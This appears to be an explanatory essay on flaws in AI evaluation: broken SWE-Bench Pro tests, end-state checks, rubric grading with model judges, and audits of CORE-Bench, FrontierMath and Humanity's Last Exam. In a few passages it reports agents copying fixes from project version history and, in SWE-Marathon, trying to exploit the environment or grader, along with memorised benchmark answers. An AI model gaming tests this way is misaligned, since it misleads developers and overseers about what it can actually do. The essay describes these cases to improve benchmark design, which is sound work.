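- instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an item from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. A solution that followed the instructions exactly therefore failed.

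The reviews disagreed most about tests that covered too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. Such tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones because they let faulty solutions pass, leaving no failure for someone to investigate.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all SWE-Bench Pro items are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because only the 286 flagged items were reviewed closely. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual items, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

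### Why the tests rejected good repairs

Both benchmarks took their tests from pull requests. A programmer who adds a test to a pull request has already written the fix, and wants to confirm that it works and to notice if somebody later breaks it. For that purpose, the test can safely refer to a helper function by name or expect an exact message. It becomes unfair only when a benchmark uses it to judge other people's solutions to the same problem. The instructions also come from ordinary development work. According to OpenAI, programmers often settled the details in long exchanges, so the original issue, the final code and the tests don't always match.

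*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. A date form crashed when a user entered an enormous year, and the issue requires only that the crash be fixed. The hidden test requires the form to return the text "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably make the form return whatever the user typed, as it already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

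To measure how common this is, Aggarwal and Hu gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each item's instructions and tests. They asked each model whether the tests would accept every correct repair that competent programmers might write if they knew the project but had not seen the tests. An item counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. On 206 items set aside to check the method, it flagged 89% of those that human audits had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. It flagged 23% of the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 35% of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because the researchers had no Pro items that they knew to be fine.

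A patch that failed on a flagged item might still be bad, so Aggarwal and Hu also changed the tests. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged items without breaking any regression test, all from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. They then had a model loosen the test requirements that seemed unjustified. Each new set of tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix and every patch that had passed before. Under the new tests, 61% of the failed patches passed.

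Loosening any test lets more patches through, including bad ones. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on items that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five items. In four of the five, the patches the researchers read missed a case that the original test rightly covered. So the 61% is an upper limit on how many of the patches were correct. If that full 61% were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the benchmark's 500 items.

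Repairing a test can make it too loose. One rewritten test accepted any complete file path containing the name "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gave no reason to accept. Other SWE-bench tests were already too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. Designers therefore need to decide separately for each requirement whether to loosen or tighten its test, and sometimes it is better to leave the test alone and state the requirement in the instructions.

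### Tests written for the benchmark

After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, follows this approach. Epoch AI describes it as 113 new tasks in 91 open-source projects, with a hand-written grader for each task that checks the software's behavior rather than its implementation. The solutions were never submitted to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

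In May 2026, Datacurve compared the graders of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. It took 30 random items from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts.

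Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's, and the model it used as a judge could have made mistakes. But the result for SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with OpenAI's later audit. The gap between the two benchmarks is also plausible, because a grader written together with the task instructions is less likely to contradict them.

In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, partly because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's version history. The Decoder reports that the change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

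AI companies have been slower to drop the older benchmarks from their announcements. Ganhotra found that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 still included a SWE-Bench Pro score, with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 carried a similar warning about several versions of SWE-bench. Both companies also gave results from internal coding tests, which avoid public exposure but can't be inspected by outsiders. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests assume, and how the model does on the cleaner items alone.

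### Checking the end state

Coding benchmarks grade what an agent leaves behind, and the same idea works for other kinds of tasks. An agent that books flights may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked". Anthropic calls the full record of what the agent wrote and did, including this message, the *transcript*, and distinguishes it from the *outcome*, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the message would accept an agent that never made the booking.

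The *end state* is the condition of the files, database or other environment after a trial. What a grader inspects depends on the task:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | How the grader can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Technical jobs on a command line, such as building the Linux operating system's core from source code | Runs tests on the files and programs that the agent produced |
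| τ-bench | Helps a simulated customer of a shop or airline | Checks that the database has the right orders or bookings |
| WebArena | Carries out tasks on websites | Looks at the final page and at the data behind it |
| OSWorld | Uses ordinary desktop software | Inspects files, settings, databases and parts of the screen |

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 17 and refund $40. The grader can check that order 17 is marked as cancelled and that the database contains one refund of $40 to the right account. It should also check that nothing else has changed, for the same reason that SWE-bench has regression tests. Otherwise an agent that cancelled every order would pass. Comparing the whole database with a stored copy of the correct result does both checks, but the designer has to exclude harmless differences, such as the time of the refund.

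Designers are often tempted to grade the sequence of steps an agent takes as well as the result, which Anthropic found too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer didn't expect. For example, a grader might require the agent to look up the customer, then open the order, then check the refund policy. It would reject an agent that opened the order first and found the customer's details there. The pylint test made the same mistake by accepting only the original programmer's way of organising the code.

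A check on the end state can be too narrow in the same way. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a customer's booking problem by using a loophole in an airline's policy. The grader failed it because the result differed from the expected one. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer, though an airline might well prefer the grader's verdict. The correct grade is unclear unless the instructions say whether the agent may use such loopholes.

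Some tasks require particular steps as well as a particular result. If company policy requires an agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, an agent that skips this step can leave the database in the same state as one that completes it. Anthropic's sample design for a refund task therefore checks both the database and whether the agent called the identity-verification tool. The general rule is to grade a step only when the instructions, or a policy the agent can read, require it.

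The final state also can't show whether an agent cheated, since the models that copied solutions from a project's history left working code. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, reports that agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of trials. Its designers had people attack the tests in advance and added several layers of checks against shortcuts. A designer can end the git history before the real repair and also keep the tests where the agent can't edit them. Reading a sample of transcripts can catch shortcuts that these measures miss.

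Other requirements have no effect that a program can check. In the same sample design, the agent is also graded on whether it showed empathy for the customer's frustration and explained the refund clearly. Neither changes the database, so Anthropic has a language model read the conversation and judge it against written statements.

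## Open-ended answers split into yes-or-no criteria

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A good response changes no database, and no stored answer covers every way to word it. The designer could have graders judge whether the response "explains the risks well", but two competent graders could easily disagree about that. Three narrower statements leave less room for argument:

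- The response says that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.
- The response names at least one sign of internal bleeding, such as black stools.
- The response tells the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen.

Each statement is a *criterion*, which a grader marks yes or no without considering the others. A list of criteria with points is a *rubric*. The same approach works for a proof ("shows that the sequence is bounded") or a business report ("gives the 2025 revenue as $4.2 million"). The designer puts the expert knowledge into the criteria, so the grader mostly has to compare each one with the response.

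Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how much this helps by having three models grade 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a plausible falsehood. With a single general-purpose rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading, but the gap between models narrowed as the criteria became more specific. Criteria that check a particular fact mattered most. Without them, the score for ranking the correct answer above the false one fell from 0.79 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance) on the hardest pairs, and many more of the pairs tied.

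A criterion can look specific and still be impossible to judge. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from four existing benchmarks for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* and discarded about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. One of these required "the most up-to-date information" without specifying a date or a source. They also dropped criteria that combined several conditions. If a criterion requires a response to name a sign of bleeding and give a safe dose, a grader may not know how to grade a response that does only one.

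### From criteria to a score

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health and, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), 48,562 criteria from physicians. *TheraAgent* (2026) puts the number of physicians at 262, from 60 countries. Criteria for content that a response should include carry positive points, and criteria for content it should avoid carry negative ones. The score is

score = points of all criteria the response meets / total of the positive points

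Suppose the three warfarin criteria are worth 5, 2 and 3 points, and a fourth, "recommends ibuprofen without any warning about warfarin", is worth −6. A response that meets only the first two scores 7/10, or 70%, and one that meets only the fourth scores −6/10, or −60%.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* cover recurring situations, such as when to send someone to an emergency department. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. The median summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

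If every criterion in a flat list is worth one point, splitting "explains the risks well" into three criteria triples the weight of that topic. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by arranging its criteria in a tree. The benchmark gives an agent a machine learning paper and has it reproduce the results without the original code. The top of the tree is the requirement that the agent reproduce the paper's core contributions. The researchers split this requirement into narrower ones until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. For 20 papers, this produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria at the ends of the branches.

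Each requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a tree has two main branches with weights 3 and 1. The agent meets one of the two equally weighted criteria in the first branch and all four in the second, so its score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5%. The second branch would still count for a quarter of the total if it were split into eight criteria instead of four.

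A response to a research problem in *FrontierScience* succeeds if it earns at least seven of the ten points in its rubric. Some rubrics allow partial credit. In one chemistry problem, a full explanation of a point earns 1.0, a vaguer one 0.5, and a wrong one nothing. FrontierScience's judge model reads the whole rubric and returns one total, whereas HealthBench's grader normally judges each criterion in a separate request. A single total makes it harder to find which point the judge got wrong.

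Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the strictest approach in CL-bench, where a response must meet every criterion to pass. The benchmark tests whether models can learn from unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country. Its 1,899 items have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and one has 114. In one item, the model had to use an invented software manual to plan an urgent drone delivery. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a function that the manual didn't contain, but it left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in which drone to use or where to send it. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models in early 2026, passed 23.7% of the items.

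### What a judge's mistakes do to the total

The same judge can be reliable enough for one of these rules and much too unreliable for another. Suppose it is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If a response must meet all 12 of an item's criteria, a perfect response passes only when the judge makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.95¹², or 54%.

If an item has ten one-point criteria and a response needs seven, a perfect response fails only when the judge makes at least four mistakes. The chance of a pass is

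Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05*ᵏ* × 0.95^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 3

which is 99.9%. The same kind of calculation gives the results for imperfect responses.

| Rule | Criteria the response really meets | Correct verdict | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 12 | Pass | 54% |
| All 12 | 11 | Fail | 3% |
| 7 of 10 | 10 | Pass | 99.9% |
| 7 of 10 | 7 | Pass | 74% |
| 7 of 10 | 6 | Fail | 14% |

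Requiring a response to meet every criterion keeps false acceptances rare but makes false rejections common. With 12 criteria, the judge would have to be right about each one 99.6% of the time to pass 95% of perfect responses. If a response only has to meet a set number of the criteria, clearly good responses are less likely to be rejected, and most errors fall on borderline ones.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a judge tends to make its mistakes on the same few responses, more of the perfect responses pass. In the extreme case, all its mistakes fall on 5% of the perfect responses, and the other 95% pass.

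Dou and colleagues checked GPT-5.1's grading on 100 CL-bench solutions and found it more than 90% accurate. This figure appears to refer to whole solutions. If so, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because models passed only 17.2% of the items on average, and a judge that failed every solution would have been right roughly 83% of the time. A better test would measure how often the judge passes solutions that experts consider perfect.

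Averaging the points is gentler. If a response really meets a share *s* of equally weighted criteria, a judge that is right 95% of the time will on average report

0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.05 + 0.9*s*

A system that really meets 80% of the criteria scores 77%, and one that meets 40% scores 41%. Random errors shrink the gap from 40 points to 36 but, given enough items, leave the two systems in the right order. But a response can earn most of the points and still be useless or dangerous.

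### How reliably models apply criteria

In Lin's experiment with exam answers, the choice of grading model made almost no difference. More reasoning effort raised a model's scores by as much as 14.3% of full marks when it was writing answers, but changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.6%. Six configurations of stronger models gave nearly the same marks as the cheaper ones. Panels of six judges were no more reliable on average than panels of two.

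The results were less encouraging for essays, where the six models received nearly identical marks whether the judges had a detailed rubric or no guidance. Lin could not say whether the essays were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

Peng and colleagues found much larger differences between judges. They tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 criteria, each paired with an AI system's response and a human verdict on whether the response met the criterion. The responses were research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and full records of coding agents' work, averaging about 49,000. Each score below is the average of how often the judge recognises a met criterion and how often it recognises an unmet one, so guessing scores 50%.

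| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The human figures are slightly too high, because the final verdicts started from the annotators' own labels. The best models are therefore about as accurate as trained people at this task.

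Some of the conflict with Lin's result comes from the choice of judges. Lin used only recent models from two families, while Peng and colleagues included small models and one from 2024. Lin acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show how weak a judge can be before its grading becomes unreliable.

The material being judged probably matters more. Lin's judges read exam answers that were typically a few hundred characters long, and most of the questions came with an official answer. A judge of a coding record may have to find every command an agent ran and check what each one returned. The table supports this explanation, since Qwen3.5-9B was within seven points of the best judge on research reports but almost 18 points behind on coding records.

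The two experiments also measured different things. Lin compared judges' total marks with one another, so opposite errors on different criteria could cancel out, while Peng and colleagues compared each verdict with a human one. Their results suggest that a designer can use a cheap judge for short answers with a clear standard, but should test the judge on human-labelled examples when the evidence is scattered through a long document.

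Judges in the second experiment made two main kinds of mistake. Some added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording. Others treated partial evidence as enough to satisfy a criterion. For example, one criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to show a user a secret key but explained that a hidden rule forbade it. The judge wrongly passed the assistant because it had protected the key.

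Judges with similar scores can make different errors. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often enforced conditions that didn't apply, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were the lenient ones. On average, pairs of these three judges shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding records. These differences would affect results more under a rule that requires a response to meet every criterion, since one strict verdict is enough to fail it.

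Peng and colleagues also tested several ways of running the judges, using six models and a fifth of the criteria. Putting four or five criteria in one request lowered every model's score on coding records, often by more than ten points, but made little difference on reports. Taking a majority vote over three to five repeated verdicts helped, and more votes added almost nothing. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so an instruction that helps one judge may harm another.

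### When the experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, so their verdicts are not always a reliable standard for testing a judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether responses met HealthBench's consensus criteria. Two to five physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The human labellers in Peng and colleagues' test agreed more often, on 90.4% of criteria, but the researchers had already removed the ambiguous criteria.

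HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with a *macro-F1* of 0.709. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by marking every criterion as met. A newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 in *MeditronFO* (2026), compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

Two judges that match the physicians about equally well can produce very different scores. Gemma-4-31B gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points more on the benchmark's hardest conversations. The comparison with physicians couldn't have revealed this, because it covers only the 34 consensus criteria. Gemma-4-31B is stricter than GPT-4.1 on those but more lenient on the far more numerous criteria written for individual conversations. HealthBench scores are therefore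 comparable only if the same judge produced them.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreements. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended mostly on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Real medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. This suggests that designers can reduce disagreement by supplying missing details, but only a little, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

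Agreement varies across medical benchmarks, so the HealthBench figures are not an upper limit for medical rubrics in general. On *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria worded identically for both. On the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), the project's own judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, across 82,500 verdicts.

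### Answers and errors that nobody foresaw

A system may produce a good answer that the expert who wrote the criteria never imagined. *FrontierScience* gives points for intermediate steps, such as deriving a particular equation, so an answer that reaches the right result by another route could lose those points. An answer can lose three points and still meet the threshold of seven, whereas CL-bench's rule allows no losses.

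A criterion can also accept more than one answer. One in CL-bench accepts either $447 million net or $533 million gross as the budget of a *Star Wars* film. When a strong response fails, an expert can read it, widen the criterion if necessary, and regrade every system.

Unforeseen mistakes are harder to deal with because a response loses no points for them. Farrow and colleagues took o3's answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and had a model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was an unchanged score.

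On HealthBench, the original answer beat the altered one only 59.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. On HealthBench Professional, a later set of questions from clinicians, the result was close to chance. Its sampled questions had only about two criteria each, compared with 11 for HealthBench. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians were certain they mattered.

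The errors were artificial, and nobody had confirmed that the original answers were free of mistakes. Even so, the experiment shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that medical advice is safe. Adding criteria for known types of error helps. A criterion about invented evidence caught 90.6% of the planted cases, but it also flagged real studies, especially ones published after the judge's training data ended.

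Farrow and colleagues also tried a separate fact check, in which a model splits a response into claims and searches for evidence on each. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and the researchers could not tell how many of the flagged claims were wrong. Until such checks improve, they are better used to choose responses for an expert to read than to set scores.

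### Criteria that depend on each other

PaperBench has three types of criteria, which check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Code that never runs can't produce matching results, so an agent that forgets to include the script for running its code loses every point for execution and results.

Starace and colleagues linked the criteria deliberately. Matching results would be enough to show that an agent had reproduced a paper, but if only the results were graded, an agent that wrote most of the code correctly without matching them would score zero. Unintended links do harm. If one criterion requires a response to name a particular drug and another requires the right dose of that drug, a response that recommends a different but equally good drug loses both points.

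The designer can merge such criteria or make the second conditional: "If the response recommends amoxicillin, it gives the correct dose." A conditional criterion should state the verdict for responses that don't meet the condition, because judges such as GPT-5.4 tend to treat the criterion as a requirement even then.

Correlated criteria also make a benchmark look larger than it is. Starace and colleagues defend their use of only 20 papers by pointing to the thousands of separate requirements. With about 416 criteria per paper, even a correlation of 0.1 between criteria for the same paper gives a design effect of 42.5, which would make the 8,316 criteria equivalent to about 196 independent ones. Error bars should therefore be calculated with the paper as the unit.

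### Points without a coherent whole

A response can earn points for many separate details without being good work overall. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had seven models complete a university assignment: choose a public dataset, analyse it, and write a short paper. A judge model graded the projects on 17 categories worth 45 points. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85%, above the students' 80% cutoff between a B+ and an A−. Yet Hughes and Alexander found that the models' abstracts and discussions often had the "right words" but conveyed little information.

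The models did lose marks for this, but they made up for it on parts that followed a template, such as titles and software tests. A designer who cares most about the argument should give it more of the points. Some criteria can also cover the whole response, such as "the conclusion follows from the results in the paper". These are harder to judge than a single fact, so a rubric needs only a few. If one mistake, such as recommending a fatal dose, would make the whole response dangerous, the designer can fail any response that makes it, whatever its total score.

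Long responses have an advantage under most rubrics because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Negative points discourage padding only when the padding contains something the rubric's writer thought to penalise. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for response length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

Criteria that are easy to check can be a poor substitute for those that show whether the work succeeded. PaperBench has a cheaper version in which the judge reads the code without running it and applies only the criteria about whether it looks correct. For OpenAI's o1, scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark.

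### What expert authors cost

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, review and revise with one of the paper's original authors, and the researchers found it hard to train other people to write them. CL-bench took about 20 hours of expert work for each of its 500 bodies of material and the accompanying items, which is some 10,000 hours in total, or more than five hours per item. Testing a judge takes further work. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours of skilled work labelling their 2,458 criteria.

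Most of the work of writing a rubric is done only once, and it makes every later grading cheaper. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, while a judge model using the finished rubric cost about $66 in 2025. A rubric is therefore most worthwhile for benchmarks that evaluators run many times.

Reusing general criteria across items saves writing time, but Farrow and colleagues found that they were worse at detecting errors than criteria written for a particular question. Models can also draft rubrics. Lin used a strong model to extract questions and grading standards from published exams, but examiners had already done the expert work of writing them.

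Lin found that judges didn't need detailed criteria if they had the official answer. This is consistent with Farrow and colleagues' finding that criteria helped mainly by giving the judge facts to check, since an official answer supplies those facts too. Lin's test was small, though, and three of its twelve questions had no official answer. If the finding holds more widely, designers can give the judge a good model answer where one exists and save the experts' time for items where good answers differ in content.

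## What ambiguous items and faulty graders cost

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and ten of them have a wrong answer key. A system that answers 80% of the other 90 correctly gets 72 of them right. If its answers never match the ten wrong keys, it scores 72%, eight percentage points below its accuracy on the correctly keyed items. If its answers match five of the wrong keys, it scores 77%.

A *broken item* is one whose verdicts nobody can trust. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, names three main causes: ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading faults, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4". Whatever the cause, the same formula gives the effect on the score:

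score = (1 − *b*)*a* + *br*

Here *b* is the share of broken items, *a* is the system's accuracy on the sound items, and *r* is its pass rate on the broken ones. In the example, *b* is 0.1, *a* is 0.8, and *r* is either 0 or 0.5.

The formula lets a reader compare a published score with an audit. By the time OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, the top score had reached 80.3%. Even a perfect system could earn only 70 points from the sound items, so at least 10.3 points came from broken ones, and the pass rate on those, *r*, was at least 34%. If the system solved 90% of the sound items, which is more realistic, 17.3 points came from broken items and *r* was 58%.

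### How systems pass broken items

Weak tests, the most obvious explanation, can't account for all the points the top system scored on broken items. The engineers in OpenAI's audit judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken, so at least 14.4 of the system's points came from broken items. They considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the system passed all of those items, at least 5 points came from items with a different main fault, such as a test that enforces an unstated detail. The AI agents judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken and 4.1% broken mainly by weak tests, which leaves at least 3.6 points. So the system passed at least 26 items by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', that a correct repair might well have failed.

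Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a programmer who follows common naming habits will sometimes choose the name a hidden test expects. Other passes probably come from memory or copying. For example, GPT-5.2 seemed to recall Django's `edit_only` setting, and agents found solutions in a project's version history.

A test can also reward a bug. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post reporting an audit of 100 random items, describes an example from the flipt project. The software has an "is not one of" operator, which should return true for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The test expects false because it dates from when the operator worked the wrong way round, so an agent must keep the bug to pass.

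According to the post, lenient tests are the most common fault. In one item, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. A reader who audited the whole benchmark replied that 15% to 24% of the items were unsolvable. If 24% were unsolvable, no system could score above 76%, so the score of 80.3% shows that either systems passed some of the items the audit counted as unsolvable or the audit was too harsh.

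*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presents MMLU-Redux, an expert review of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. It suggests that matching faulty keys may be evidence that a model memorised the questions. But random guessing among four options would match about a quarter of the wrong keys, so only a clearly higher rate is suspicious.

### Why the damage grows as models improve

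A few unsolvable items hardly matter while models fail most of the valid ones. Suppose 5% of a benchmark is unsolvable, so *r* is zero.

| Accuracy on sound items | Score | Share of all failures that come from broken items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

If 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and always marked wrong, a model that gets 95% of the sound items right will owe about half of its recorded failures to the faulty ones. A developer who reads those failures to find out what the model can't do will spend about half the time on the benchmark's faults. Progress also looks slower than it is. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on the sound items has halved its real failures, but its recorded failure rate falls by only about a third, from 14.5% to 9.75%.

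When its developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and few of the grading faults were apparent. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, with ten recorded failures. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers read its responses by hand and marked eight more as correct, often because the agent had used a valid method they hadn't anticipated. They also removed an item whose dataset was no longer available at the web address given. The final score was 95%, with two real failures left.

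Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the developers' own *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, before anyone changed a grade. Correcting for the faulty items then raised the score to 95%. The scaffold therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise, and the faulty items for about 17. People often report only the overall rise from 42% to 95%, which makes the grading look worse than it was.

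The correction also covers only one system. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the top entry at 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual checking. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has 62.2% and no corrected score. The gap is 15.6 points under the original grader. Comparing 95.5% with 62.2% would more than double it, but the second agent may have lost marks to the same faults. A designer who finds a grading error therefore needs to regrade every system.

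When models score near 100%, their remaining failures can still be real mistakes rather than the result of faulty questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and each solved at least one question in every family. But they got all four questions in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average. Since the models could do each kind of task at least sometimes, most of these failures probably reflect unreliability. A family could still contain a faulty question, but faulty answer keys wouldn't easily explain why 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

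### Grading errors that fall at random

Sometimes every item is sound but the grader makes occasional mistakes. Let *x* be the false rejection rate, as a share of correct responses, and *y* the false acceptance rate, as a share of incorrect ones. A system that really answers a share *p* of the items correctly will on average score

*p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*y* = *y* + (1 − *x* − *y*)*p*

If a grader marks a fraction *x* of correct answers wrong and a fraction *y* of wrong answers right, it multiplies any true difference between two systems by 1 − *x* − *y*. If *x* is 10% and *y* is 5%, the factor is 0.85. Systems that answer 70% and 60% of items correctly will score 64.5% and 56%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5.

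A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of items needed to detect a gap is proportional to 1 divided by its square, and 1/0.85² is about 1.4. A comparison that needs 1,000 items with a perfect grader needs about 1,400 with this one. This holds for systems in the middle of the scale. For two systems near 90%, the figure is about 2.3 times as many items, because wrongly rejected answers also make the results more variable. (Both figures assume unrelated items. Items that share a source need the correction for clustering as well.)

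With enough items, errors of this kind leave the order of the systems intact as long as the grader makes mistakes equally often for every system. Suppose system A answers 70% of the items correctly and system B 65%, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers from both. If it rejects 15% of A's correct answers because A formats them unusually, but only 2% of B's, then A scores 61% and B scores about 65%. Adding items would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

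Anthropic describes a case in which models lost marks for following instructions. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, asked agents in some items to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models such as Claude that stopped at the stated score failed, while models that ignored the target did better.

### FrontierMath's errors

Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the benchmark's release in November 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. They compared this rate with error rates in other major benchmarks, and planned to hold more reviews and reward people who found errors.

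In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrected and removed problems make up 42% of the original 350, so the real figure was about eight times the earlier one.

The second reviewers probably missed so many errors because the problems are so hard. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily miss a mistake in it. By 2026, models could work through many of the problems independently and give reviewers an answer to compare with the key.

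Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while model rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. If every error had made a problem impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions and answers, with repeated attempts by several models as extra evidence. They accepted 668 items unchanged, repaired and rechecked 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, for reasons such as disagreement between experts or a need for knowledge the reviewers lacked.

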